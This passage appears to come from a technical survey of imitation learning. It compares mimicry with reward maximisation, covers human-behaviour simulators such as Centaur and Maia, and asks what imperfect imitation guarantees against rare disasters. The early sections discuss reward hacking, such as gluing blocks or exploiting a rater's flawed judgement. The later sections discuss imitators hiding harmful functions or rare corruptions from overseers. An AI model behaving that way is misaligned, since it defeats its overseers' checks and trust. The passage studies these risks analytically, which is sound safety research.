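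Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe less likely, because only the human chooses actions for their effects on the world. A judge that could recognise a catastrophic action would also take it as a sign that the AI system had produced it. The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen objected that a system limited to what both human and machine can do sounded like the worst of both worlds, or at best no improvement on ordinary imitation. In the blocks example, it clearly improves on ordinary imitation, since a slowly built stack is better than a collapsed one. The objection is stronger when the human and the machine share few abilities.

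Christiano pointed out that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks that current systems can manage and demonstrate them in ways those systems can copy.

### Rewarding results

A developer can also reward the robot for completed stacks instead of comparing it with the human. The best robot then never fails, so it is more reliable than the human. Christiano called this kind of maximisation a sensible response and the only one that researchers really understood at the time. The reward could depend on the outcome, or on a person's rating of how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour.

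Choosing actions for their reward gives up the copycat's main advantage, which is that it never does anything its user would not do. A robot rewarded for every standing pile of blocks might glue the blocks together. If the reward comes from a person's ratings, a search for the highest-rated action may find one that exploits a flaw in the person's judgement.

Christiano later mentioned a compromise, which is to maximise the reward while penalising the system for moving too far from an attempted imitation. Suppose the system maximises

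$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q_0),$$

where $Q_0$ is the attempted imitation, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best $Q$ multiplies the probability of each output under $Q_0$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If $Q_0$ stacks slowly in 1% of attempts, a completed stack earns 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the new robot completes the stack 99.6% of the time.

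But if $Q_0$ always fails, no reward can help, because any chance of stacking makes the penalty infinite. So the compromise works only if training stops before the robot becomes the best imitator by the usual measures.

### Is plain prediction good enough?

Cohen did not see why a good approximation of ideal sequence prediction would go wrong. Such a predictor starts with many hypotheses about how the human behaves, updates their probabilities as it sees more actions, and acts by sampling from its predictions. In effect, it minimises the KL divergence from the human to the imitator. Cohen accepted that it could fail as the robot does if it had too little data or approximated the ideal badly, but he argued that it would still learn every human ability it is able to learn. Christiano had complained that people want a completed stack. Cohen regarded this as just a wish for a safe system that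 solves the task directly, and thought that anyone who can show such a system is safe should use it instead of an imitator.

The block-stacking robot meets Cohen's description but is still useless, because the only part of the human's behaviour it can learn is how to fail. It could stack blocks slowly, but no human demonstrates this. Cohen's argument is stronger when the imitator's limits come from computation instead of from a slow arm. He thought a practical approximation was probably achievable because human brains already produce human behaviour with limited resources. If an imitator has resources comparable to a brain's, the gap between it and the human may be small enough not to matter.

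That argument does not cover agents that are more capable than a human. Christiano later explained that *Against mimicry* was mostly about imitating an "amplified" agent, such as a person working with many AI assistants. The imitator would be meant to do the whole team's work faster and more cheaply. A single, cheaper system may not be able to reproduce the team's behaviour, so it may be in the robot's position on many tasks.

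### How far training can miss the best available imitator

Even if one of the available imitators is good, training may not find it. Rohatgi and colleagues measured this problem by comparing the imitator that training selects with the best candidate. They looked for guarantees of the form

$$D_H^2(\text{selected}, \text{agent}) \;\le\; C \cdot \min_{\text{candidates}} D_H^2(\text{candidate}, \text{agent}) + \text{sampling error},$$

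where $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between complete runs and the sampling error vanishes as the number of records grows. If $C$ is a small constant, the selected imitator is nearly as good as the best one. *Learning When to Stop* takes a similar approach for predictable agents. That paper (2026) measures each candidate by its chance of departing from the agent at any point in a run, and takes the candidate with the lowest chance as its benchmark.

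For log loss, $C$ can grow in proportion to the length of the run. One of the constructions from Rohatgi and colleagues shows why. Suppose an agent writes pages of 1,000 tokens. In response to one request in 10,000 it writes only "b", and otherwise it writes only "a". Training has to choose between two models:

- Model A is perfect except on the rare requests, where it gives "b" a probability of one half at every token. Almost all of its pages for these requests are wrong, which makes 0.01% of all its pages.
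- Model B handles the rare requests perfectly. On another type of request, which makes up 7% of the total, it gets the first token wrong one time in five. About 1.4% of all its pages are wrong.

Model A is much better, with about one wrong page for every 140 of model B's. But its log loss on each rare request is $1{,}000 \times \ln 2 = 693$ nats, or 0.069 nats per page on average. Model B's log loss is only $\ln(5/4) = 0.22$ nats on 7% of pages, an average of 0.016 per page. Selecting by log loss therefore favours model B, however many records there are. The rankings differ because a wrong page counts once whatever its length, while the log loss for getting it wrong grows with every token.

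If candidates can give the agent's tokens probabilities much lower than one half, $C$ can be even larger, and if those probabilities can be zero, $C$ has no limit. Rohatgi and colleagues found a partial remedy for cases where the agent's own probabilities are available, as in distillation. During training, the developer mixes a tiny share of the agent's probability into the imitator's, so that no single token has an enormous effect. $C$ still grows with length, but apart from logarithmic factors it no longer depends on how small the candidates' probabilities are.

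No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can do much better in general. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, for some sets of candidates, $C$ must grow at least in proportion to length, even if the method is given the agent's exact probabilities. Their proof uses a case in which the best candidate's squared distance from the agent is only $2^{-H}$ for runs of $H$ tokens. At 1,000 tokens, multiplying that distance by 1,000 makes no practical difference, so the example of models A and B is better evidence than the theorem that the problem can matter.

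### The computational cost of doing better

A method from statistics, the $\rho$-estimator, keeps $C$ constant at any length. It compares candidates in pairs on complete runs. If $r$ is the probability that one candidate gave to a run, divided by the probability that its rival gave, the candidate's penalty for that run is

$$\tau(r) = \frac{\sqrt{1/r} - 1}{\sqrt{1/r} + 1}.$$

The penalty always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so no single run can dominate the total. The method compares each candidate's highest total penalty against any rival and selects the candidate for which this is lowest. On a rare request, model A's penalty against model B is almost 1, which adds 0.0001 to the average. On the 7% of pages where model B is careless, $r$ is 1.25 and the penalty is $-0.056$, which contributes $-0.0039$. This more than offsets the rare request, so the method selects model A.

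Checking every pair of candidates is infeasible for a language model, because it has a practically endless number of possible settings. Training can reduce log loss one token at a time, but the $\rho$-estimator requires the probabilities of whole runs and a joint search for the best candidate and its strongest competing candidate.

Rohatgi and colleagues asked whether any fast method could do better. They studied a simplified language model that computes its next-token probabilities from a fixed list of features and learns only their weights. For this model, training on log loss is fast, and it works well if an exact copy is possible. If an exact copy is not possible, no fast method can make $C$ grow more slowly than every power of the length, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. That problem is to find which bits of a string determine whether an answer is odd or even,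 when some of the answers are wrong. There could still be a fast method for which $C$ grows with, say, the square root of the length. The result also does not apply if the learner can see the agent's probabilities.

More computation can partly reduce $C$. When there are only two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues' method divides each run into blocks of $K$ tokens and learns each block as a unit, which reduces $C$ from about $H$ to about $H/K$. The running time is polynomial for any fixed $K$, but it rises very steeply with $K$. With $K = H^{1/3}$, which is 10 for runs of 1,000 tokens, $C$ falls from about 1,000 to about 100. The running time is then roughly exponential in $H^{2/3}$, which is 100 for these runs, and $e^{100}$ is about $10^{43}$.

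These are worst cases. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) notes that the hardness result seems at odds with practice, since language models perform well even though human writing probably does not match any candidate exactly. Real text may lack the structure that makes the worst cases hard. Rohatgi and colleagues also say that their measure of the gap may be too pessimistic when the reward is known to have a simple form, as Abbeel and Ng assumed.

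They also question whether the guarantee means much when even the best candidate is far from the agent. The block-stacking robot is an example. If it fails a fraction $f$ of the time, its squared Hellinger distance from the human is $2 - 2\sqrt{0.05f}$, which is 1.90 when it fails 5% of the time and 1.55 when it always fails. A method that found the best available imitator by this measure, however much computation it used, would choose the robot that never completes a stack.

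## Imitations of people: accurate prediction and lifelike simulation compared

Psychologists and social scientists would like imitations of people that could take part in experiments or answer surveys in place of human participants. A developer can test such an imitation by having it predict what real people did next, or by letting it act alone and comparing its behaviour with that of real people. An exact copy would pass both tests, but existing models sometimes do well on one and badly on the other.

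### Centaur and the next choice

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the data from 90% of the participants. They computed log loss only on the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict those responses rather than the wording of the instructions.

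In the main test, Centaur receives the instructions and everything a participant has seen and done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next response. For the remaining 10% of participants, its average log loss was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual response a probability of about 64% ($e^{-0.44}$), while the others gave it 56% or 57%. It predicted responses better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its loss was also lower than theirs when the story around a familiar task changed (0.51 against 0.61) and when a two-option task gained a third option (0.42 against 0.98).

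After each prediction, the participant's actual choice is added to Centaur's input, so the next prediction is based on what the participant did even if the last prediction was wrong. A simulated participant's record contains only its own choices, so its errors are not corrected in this way.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad simulator

Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, had already warned psychologists that a model can predict behaviour well without being able to simulate it. In their analogy, a weather forecaster who always says that tomorrow will be like today will be right more often than chance, but could not produce a realistic year of weather.

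Their main example is a reversal task. A participant repeatedly chooses between two symbols, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Partway through, the two swap without warning. Suppose a participant chooses the first symbol for 50 trials and the second for the next 50. Consider two models of this participant:

- The repeater ignores rewards and repeats the previous choice 98 times out of 99.
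- The tracker follows the rewards and picks the better symbol 90% of the time.

The repeater predicts better, with a log loss of 0.056 nats per choice against the tracker's 0.105. But when both start with the first symbol and then run on their own previous choices, the repeater never switches in 37% of runs and switches at arbitrary moments in the rest. On the last trial, it picks the better symbol only 43% of the time, compared with 90% for the tracker.

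Palminteri and colleagues found the same pattern in choices generated by a simple learning program. A repetition model fitted the choices better than a model that responded to wins and losses, but could not reproduce the reversal. They recommended that researchers simulate their models as well as fit them. Up to 82% of the modelling studies they surveyed had not done this.

Researchers can also overlook a model's flaws when they test it by simulation, because they check only the patterns they think of. In a second example, a standard learning model fitted the reversal accurately but did not capture how each choice depended on the previous one. A model based only on past choices captured that dependence and had the better overall fit.

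### Centaur on its own

Binz and colleagues agreed that simulation is the stronger test and ran it on three tasks. In the horizon task, people choose between two options and have either one or six free choices in which to use what they learn. Centaur's average score was 54.12 and people's was 52.78, each with a standard deviation of about 2.9. Binz and colleagues counted the averages as equivalent if they differed by less than three points, which is a loose standard because three points is about one standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a judge trying to tell Centaur from a person by a single score has an advantage of 0.18 at the measured gap and would have 0.40 at a gap of three points.

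A second task, which separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat actions that were rewarded, gave stronger evidence. Centaur's simulated participants included both kinds and mixtures of the two, so Centaur had learned something about how people differ, not only how the average person behaves.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, compared prediction and simulation on three tasks and were less impressed.

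| Task | Centaur as predictor | Centaur on its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Better than Llama | Weaker reversal than Llama; some runs never switched |
| Horizon | About as good as a specialised model | No human-like effect of having more choices left |
| Card sorting (not in its training data) | Worse than a specialised model | Many more errors than people |

The reversal result is the most striking because Llama predicted worse than Centaur but simulated better. However, the choices they had to predict were made by a learning program, not by people. The experiment shows that the two tests can give conflicting results about Centaur, but not how far either model is from a human on this task.

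Binz and colleagues reported human-like scores and exploration on the horizon task, based on average reward and how strongly each simulated participant favoured the less familiar option. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how often the model picked the better option as its remaining choices ran out. Their results don't necessarily conflict, because a simulation can get the averages right and still explore at the wrong times.

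The theory of log loss explains how Centaur could predict so well and still go wrong. Nobody knows the entropy of people's choices, but suppose it were 0.42 nats per choice, just below Centaur's loss of 0.44. The avoidable loss would be 0.02 nats per choice, or 2 nats over a run of 100 choices. At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 1 on a judge's advantage, which is already the largest advantage possible.

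Centaur may also rely heavily on the participant's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with a command to always press J. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the cognitive models on all four tasks. On two tasks, they did so even when Centaur was given only the sequence of key presses. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and exploits statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

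The instruction to press J is not a fair test of prediction, because the participants never received it and kept pressing both keys. Anyone predicting their choices from the record should ignore it. The result is more worrying for simulation. A researcher trying out a new experiment has no human choices to supply, so the simulated participants have to respond to the instructions.

Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object instead that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. That matters for a theory of the mind, but as Namazova and colleagues point out, a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. It may not even need to be very accurate if its users check every result against people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated participants in fifty experiments to develop psychological theories, tested the theories in ten experiments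 with real people, and reports that such theories can carry over to humans.

### A classifier judges whole runs

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this with a trained judge in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. Three of the paper's four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that verifies that users are people, and two of the four helped develop Centaur.

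Ninety-seven people, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first did 30 short tasks. On 13 of the tasks, the models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier given only those scores ranked a random person as more human than a random machine 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. That figure rose to 88% when the classifier was instead given data on how participants reached their scores, such as how often they repeated a winning choice.

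Centaur reads only text, so the researchers tested it on three of the tasks. The classifier labelled 44% of Centaur's runs as human, compared with at most 20% for the three general-purpose models. Calculating the classifier's advantage also requires the share of real people's runs that it labels as human. If that share were 90%, for example, its advantage against Centaur would be 0.90 − 0.44 = 0.46.

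The test was lenient because the classifier was trained on runs from other models, none from Centaur, and because each task had at most ten trials. A classifier trained on Centaur's own runs, or given longer ones, would probably do better.

Rmus and colleagues also compared two ways of training an imitator. The first was ordinary next-choice prediction on each task. They expected small deviations to add up over a session, and the classifier took 42% of these models' runs for human. The second kept the same training but also made the model play through whole runs, feeding its own choices back to it. It then added a penalty proportional to

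$$\sum_k w_k \left(\frac{f_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2,$$

where $f_k$ is the model's value for a feature of the run, such as how often it stays with the same deck of cards, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the human average and standard deviation, and $w_k$ is a weight. With this penalty, the classifier took 66% of the runs for human.

Most of the gain was limited to the features in the penalty. When the researchers put only some features in the penalty and judged the models on others from the same task, models trained with the penalty fooled the classifier 39% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained only on next choices. On a different task, the figures were 20% and 17%. As in apprenticeship learning, the success of matching selected averages depended on choosing the right features beforehand.

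### Scoring people against themselves

Imitating a particular person is harder than imitating a typical one. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript and asked it to answer the survey questions as that person would. They removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

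The study became known for its 85% figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the simulations' rate of agreement with people's answers divided by the rate at which people agreed with their own earlier answers, rather than the share of answers the simulations got right. Simulations given only a person's demographic details scored about 70% on this scale.

Park and colleagues' revised paper, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw agreement rates. The third column of the table shows each rate divided by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The last column shows each rate rescaled so that 0% is the result of giving everyone the most common answer and 100% is people's own consistency.

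| Who or what answers | Agreement rate | Divided by self-agreement | Progress from most common answer to self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0 |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

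Dividing by self-agreement makes the score fairer, because an imitator should not be expected to match answers that the person would not repeat. The 70/30 agent agrees with itself only 58% of the time, so a perfect copy also matches it 58% of the time and gets a normalised score of 100%.

However, normalised scores can exceed 100%. Always answering "yes" for this agent scores 121%. If every survey question were yes/no and people were equally consistent on all of them, a self-agreement of 79.5% would mean that they gave their usual answer 88% of the time. An imitator that always gave each person's usual answer would then score 111%. Normalising rescales the agreement rate but still rewards predicting the most likely answer every time. It also lets success on questions where people waver make up for failure on questions where they hold firm views.

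The normalised figure also doesn't show how much an imitator can achieve without knowing anything about the individual. Giving everyone the same answer scores 75%, so an interview that raises the score to 87% closes about half the gap to 100%. That is a good result, but more modest than "87% accurate" suggests. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also asked the simulations for probabilities and scored them with the Brier score, which does not reward exaggerated confidence.

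Park and colleagues separately checked whether the simulated sample matched the statistical properties of a human one. Simulations based on demographics vary less than people do, and their attitudes track ideology more closely. Adding interviews and survey answers closed 57% of the first gap and 60% of the second, but this did not help with economic games played for real money, where the simulations remained more rational than people.

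### Digital twins that are too alike

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model that has detailed information about one person and answers on their behalf. An earlier study of more than 2,000 twins reported 72% accuracy, or 88% of people's consistency with their own answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave such twins a harder test. Each twin had its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins and their counterparts then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation.

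Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. They also measured the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the humans' answers, which is high when people who give higher answers than others have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

| What the model knows | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
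|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Nearly all the accuracy comes from knowing how people in general tend to answer. The 500 answers improved accuracy over demographics by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant, though they improved the correlation more.

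The accuracy measure also favours twins that are too alike. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 7. A model that answers 4 for everyone is off by 1.71 points on average, an accuracy of 0.71. A model that draws each answer at random from the correct distribution, without using any information about individuals, is off by 2.29 points and scores only 0.62. Yet the second model reproduces the population's spread of answers, which the first removes entirely. Peng and colleagues' twins did vary less than people, and a developer using this measure has little reason to fix that.

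Park and colleagues' original study reported much higher correlations, but as Peng and colleagues note, it calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements most people agree with. Someone who wants to know which customers will like a product needs the correlation across people.

The twins may be good enough for other purposes. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error to expect from asking eight to ten people. They could help a researcher choose between drafts of a question, but they would be a poor replacement for a survey of a thousand people.

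The two studies disagree about the value of personal information, perhaps because they tested different things. Park and colleagues used established survey questions, a newer model and exact matches, whereas Peng and colleagues included many new questions and gave credit for near misses. Neither set of results comes from judges trying to tell a simulation from the real person. An earlier study, *Generative Agents* (2023), did use human judges. Its 100 participants compared interview answers for simulated characters in a virtual town, including some answers written by a person. They judged whether the answers were believable for an invented character, so their judgments could not be checked against a real person's answers.

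### Simulated survey populations

Pollsters usually care more about how many people hold an opinion than about who holds it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) therefore scores simulated respondents by the total variation distance between their answers and those of real groups. Its model had an average distance of 0.045 on new questions from surveys it had seen in training, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.056 for using the national figure.

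At a distance of 0.045, a judge who sees one answer has almost no advantage, but a real survey is large enough to reveal the difference. If a yes/no question splits 70/30 and the simulation is off by 0.045, the best judge can be right 95% of the time with about 1,100 answers. The national figure alone also comes close, so most of the score comes from knowledge of the country and only a little from knowledge of the group.

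Matching people's answers to each question separately does not guarantee realistic simulated respondents, just as a coin-tosser matches the alternating agent's single answers but not its pairs of answers. The simulated respondents could combine opinions that hardly anyone holds together. Language models tend to make the opposite error. Park and colleagues found that simulated answers to different questions were too strongly correlated.

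### Chess programs that play like people

Chess is convenient for comparing these measures because the rules are fixed, the records are enormous and every player has a rating. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program trained to make the move that a human of a given rating would make. Ordinary chess programs imitate people poorly, even when weakened to a human level, because they do not make human mistakes. Maia matches over 50% of human moves, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a paper on human-machine chess teams that is unrelated to the psychology model. Players have more than 30 legal moves on average, so this is far above chance.

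Some of Maia's misses are unavoidable because players with the same rating choose different moves in the same position, but others come from the model. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia. Another weakness of the original Maia was that it used separate programs for different ratings. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces them with a single model, and also scores it on whether its predictions are consistent across skill levels.

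A program trained to match human moves as often as possible can end up playing less like a human. Suppose players at a given skill level blunder in 5% of positions, but the most likely move in every position is a sound one. A program that always plays the most likely move gets the best possible matching score and never blunders, whereas the players get through 40 moves without a blunder in only 13% of games. The program would be stronger than the people it imitates, and after a few games an opponent would notice that it was too steady.

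A chess player's opponent sees how long the player thinks and when they resign, as well as the moves. A program that matched every human move but always replied instantly would have a perfect score for move matching and still be easy to recognise as a program. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, a program that also learns thinking time and resignation from human games. Its main automatic measure is still move matching, on which it can be compared with Maia. Allie's developers knew of no earlier program to compare it with on thinking time and resignations.

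*Modeling the Centaur* tested Maia in unfamiliar positions by teaming it with Leela, a much stronger program, and choosing at random between their suggested moves. Maia's moves still showed most of the human biases the researchers looked for. One exception was that Maia was no more reluctant than Leela to move pieces backwards, a kind of move people tend to overlook. This result is reassuring but limited, because having some human biases is a much weaker requirement than being hard to distinguish from a human opponent.

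### Conflicting criteria or a weak model

When a simulation looks wrong, either accurate prediction and lifelike simulation conflict or the model is not good enough. A conflict is clearest when one imitator predicts better and another simulates better, as happened with Centaur and Llama on the reversal task, although the choices there came from a program. In surveys and chess, the conflict arises because the agreement rate favours always predicting the most common response over copying people perfectly.

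Centaur's card-sorting result shows only that Centaur models the task poorly, because a specialised model beat it on both tests. The low correlations of digital twins also reflect weak models, since a better model of each person would raise them without making the sample less realistic. In Park and colleagues' study, richer information both improved accuracy on survey questions and reduced most of the distortions, so accurate prediction and lifelike simulation did not yet conflict there.

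In Rmus and colleagues' training experiment, adding whole-run features made the imitators harder to detect than next-choice training alone. This suggests that the two objectives reward different things at the accuracy these models reach. The share of runs that fooled the classifier does not show whether the added features reduced predictive accuracy. Comparing the log loss of both versions on the same unseen participants would test this.

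## Rare and hidden failures: what an imperfect imitation guarantees

A poor simulation of a survey respondent wastes a researcher's time. An imitator that makes decisions in place of a trusted person can do far more harm, so anyone relying on it will want to know whether it could do something terrible that the person would not do.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. An imitator that did both would be imitating humans extremely poorly and would be easy to tell from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it will probably do neither.

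This kind of argument works for any disaster if the copy is exact, because the copy then causes each disaster as often as the agent does. Real imitators are only close to the agent, and what follows depends on how we measure closeness.

### A one-in-a-billion disaster

Suppose each decision by an agent $P$ has a probability of $10^{-9}$ of causing a disaster. The table shows how likely the disaster can be under an imitator $Q$ that meets various standards of closeness to $P$.

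| Standard the imitator meets | Highest possible chance of disaster per decision |
|---|---|
| Errs in at most 0.1% of decisions | 0.001 |
| Total variation distance of at most 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Log loss at most 0.001 nats above the minimum | 0.001 |
| $D_{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$ of at most 0.01 nats | 0.0008 |
| No output more than twice as likely as under the agent | 0.000000002 |

An imitator with a total variation distance of 0.001 from the agent can move 0.001 of probability from ordinary outputs to the disaster. No judge would have an advantage above 0.001 on one decision, but the risk of disaster would be a million times higher than the agent's. Over 1,000 decisions, the agent would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and the imitator would have a 63% chance.

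The change raises log loss by only $-\ln 0.999 \approx 0.001$ nats, because its only effect on the loss comes from making ordinary outputs slightly less likely.

The reverse divergence does take the disaster into account, but in proportion to how often the imitator causes it. If that probability is $q$, the divergence is

$$q \ln\frac{q}{10^{-9}} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-10^{-9}}.$$

For $q = 0.0008$ the first logarithm is 13.6, but multiplying it by $q$ gives only 0.011 nats, and the total is about 0.010. However, a finite limit on the divergence rules out any disaster that the agent would never cause, because any chance of one makes the divergence infinite.

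Only a limit on the ratio of probabilities protects well against a disaster that is possible but extremely unlikely. If $Q(y) \le c\,P(y)$ for every output $y$, adding up the probabilities of the outputs in any event shows that the event is at most $c$ times as likely under the imitator as under the agent. The other standards in the table limit differences, or averages that a rare event hardly affects. Even a ratio limit weakens over a long run if it applies only to single outputs. A factor of 1.01 per output could grow to $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, over 1,000 outputs.

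Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, explain why ratios of probabilities matter. People tolerate many bad events with a one-in-ten chance, but they take care to keep devastating ones very unlikely. An increase from 1% to 2% should therefore worry us much less than one from $10^{-9}$ to 1%. A trusted person who would almost never do something may have a very good reason.

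Such a guarantee has to come from how the imitator works, because observation alone cannot establish it. To be 95% confident that the chance of disaster per decision is below $10^{-9}$, a developer would have to watch about three billion decisions without seeing a disaster.

### Near in what sense?

Other harmful outputs may be common but hard to recognise. Yudkowsky (2018) discussed this problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a response to Christiano's plan to build capable AI systems from many imitated people working together. He liked the idea that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the person. If a developer instead rewards a system for writing a program that solves a puzzle, the developer can easily check that the program solves it, but will find it much harder to check that it does nothing else. An exact imitation of an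 honest programmer would not have this problem.

Yudkowsky asked how quickly this protection disappears as the imitation becomes less exact, and on what measure an imperfect imitation counts as "near" the original. He considered three cases:

- **Small changes in output.** Yudkowsky expected the protection to disappear quickly if a clever system chose the changes. For example, deleting the word "not" from a 10,000-word contract changes 0.01% of the words but can reverse what the contract requires.
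- **Slightly less intelligence.** If an imitator behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, and developers knew that this was the only difference, the protection would be good. Such an imitator would make more mistakes but would not hide harmful functions in its programs.
- **Passing the Turing test.** This gives no protection against any harmful property that a human judge cannot detect.

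Lower intelligence is not a distance between distributions. A slightly less intelligent Christiano might differ from the real one in every paragraph, and a careful judge might soon notice. Yudkowsky would still trust it more than a system that no human could distinguish from Christiano, because he would know where its errors came from.

Better judges can detect more of an imitator's properties, but not all of them. For instance, no feasible judge could detect that an imitator's apparently random choices came from a pseudorandom generator with a secret key. Log loss can penalise a harmful property that nobody recognises, but if the property is rare, detecting the penalty takes an enormous number of records.

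Yudkowsky illustrated how many samples it can take to rule out a bad predictor, using a system that corrupts one message in a million. The system has to take a millionth of its probability away from the genuine messages, so each genuine message provides only about a millionth of a nat of evidence against it. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the system takes about seven million samples, and in his example each sample was a person thinking for a day. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a fixed number of samples for each bad predictor, but he did not describe one.

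Yudkowsky also thought that imitating a person exactly was harder than outperforming them. Imitating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku so well that a scholar cannot tell the difference requires more of a program than beating him does. A system that could imitate people perfectly might therefore be dangerous in its own right.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem of hidden harmful properties, but he did not think it was achievable or plan to rely on it. He expected his imitators to make many mistakes, and wanted to ensure that none of these mistakes served a harmful purpose. He proposed two safeguards, the first being a more capable overseer who could inspect the system's internal workings and check whether it had chosen an action for a harmful effect. Developers would also look for situations in which the system was likely to behave badly, or for proof that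 it would not. Christiano thought both safeguards would be hard to achieve, and said he would largely lose hope for his approach if either proved impossible.

Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agreed that similar outputs are not enough, but they disagreed about whether anyone could learn enough about what causes the differences to rely on an imperfect copy.

### Predictors that may say "I don't know"

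An imitator can avoid some errors by asking the agent whenever it is unsure. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* recommends this when one mistake could be catastrophic and new questions may not resemble the training data. The standard theory is called KWIK, for "knows what it knows", and *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) credits it to Li and colleagues (2008). For each question, a KWIK learner must either give a prediction within $\varepsilon$ of a good one or say that it doesn't know, in which case it sees the correct answer.

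Arbital explains the method with 100 experts who answer yes/no questions, one of whom is always right. The learner answers only when all the experts who have made no mistakes so far agree. When they disagree, it asks for the correct answer and eliminates at least one expert, so it asks at most 99 times and never makes a mistake. A learner that followed the majority of the remaining experts would always answer. If it saw the correct answers afterwards, it would make at most six mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those experts. Asking up to 99 questions to avoid up to six mistakes is worthwhile when one mistake could be a disaster.

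With many more possibilities, asking becomes impractical. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a case in which the learner may need $2^n - 1$ examples before it is sure. Suppose a form has 20 yes/no boxes, and the clerk approves every combination except one. There are 1,048,576 combinations, so a learner that is not allowed to be wrong could have to ask about 1,048,575 of them. *Online Learning with Abstention* describes a relaxed version of KWIK, due to Sayedi and colleagues (2010), that allows a fixed number of mistakes. If one mistake is allowed here, the learner can guess "approve" every time without asking, but its one mistake will be on the only form the clerk would refuse.

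KWIK also has a weakness when the agent's behaviour is probabilistic. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ applies to the difference between probabilities, so an imitator that acts on predictions within 0.001 of the truth can still raise a one-in-a-billion risk to one in a thousand.

### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that limits the ratio of probabilities instead. Their design also does not need the assumption, common in earlier theory, that the imitator can start again after a failure. That assumption holds for a driving system that gets a new car after every crash, but not for a sales representative, who cannot restart a relationship with a client.

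The imitator works as follows:

1. It gives each of many hypotheses about the agent a weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the agent act.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these leading hypotheses gives it.
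4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the agent to act.

Suppose the refund clerk says "yes" 70% of the time under one leading hypothesis and 60% of the time under the other. The imitator says "yes" 60% of the time, says "no" 30% of the time, and asks the clerk the other 10% of the time.

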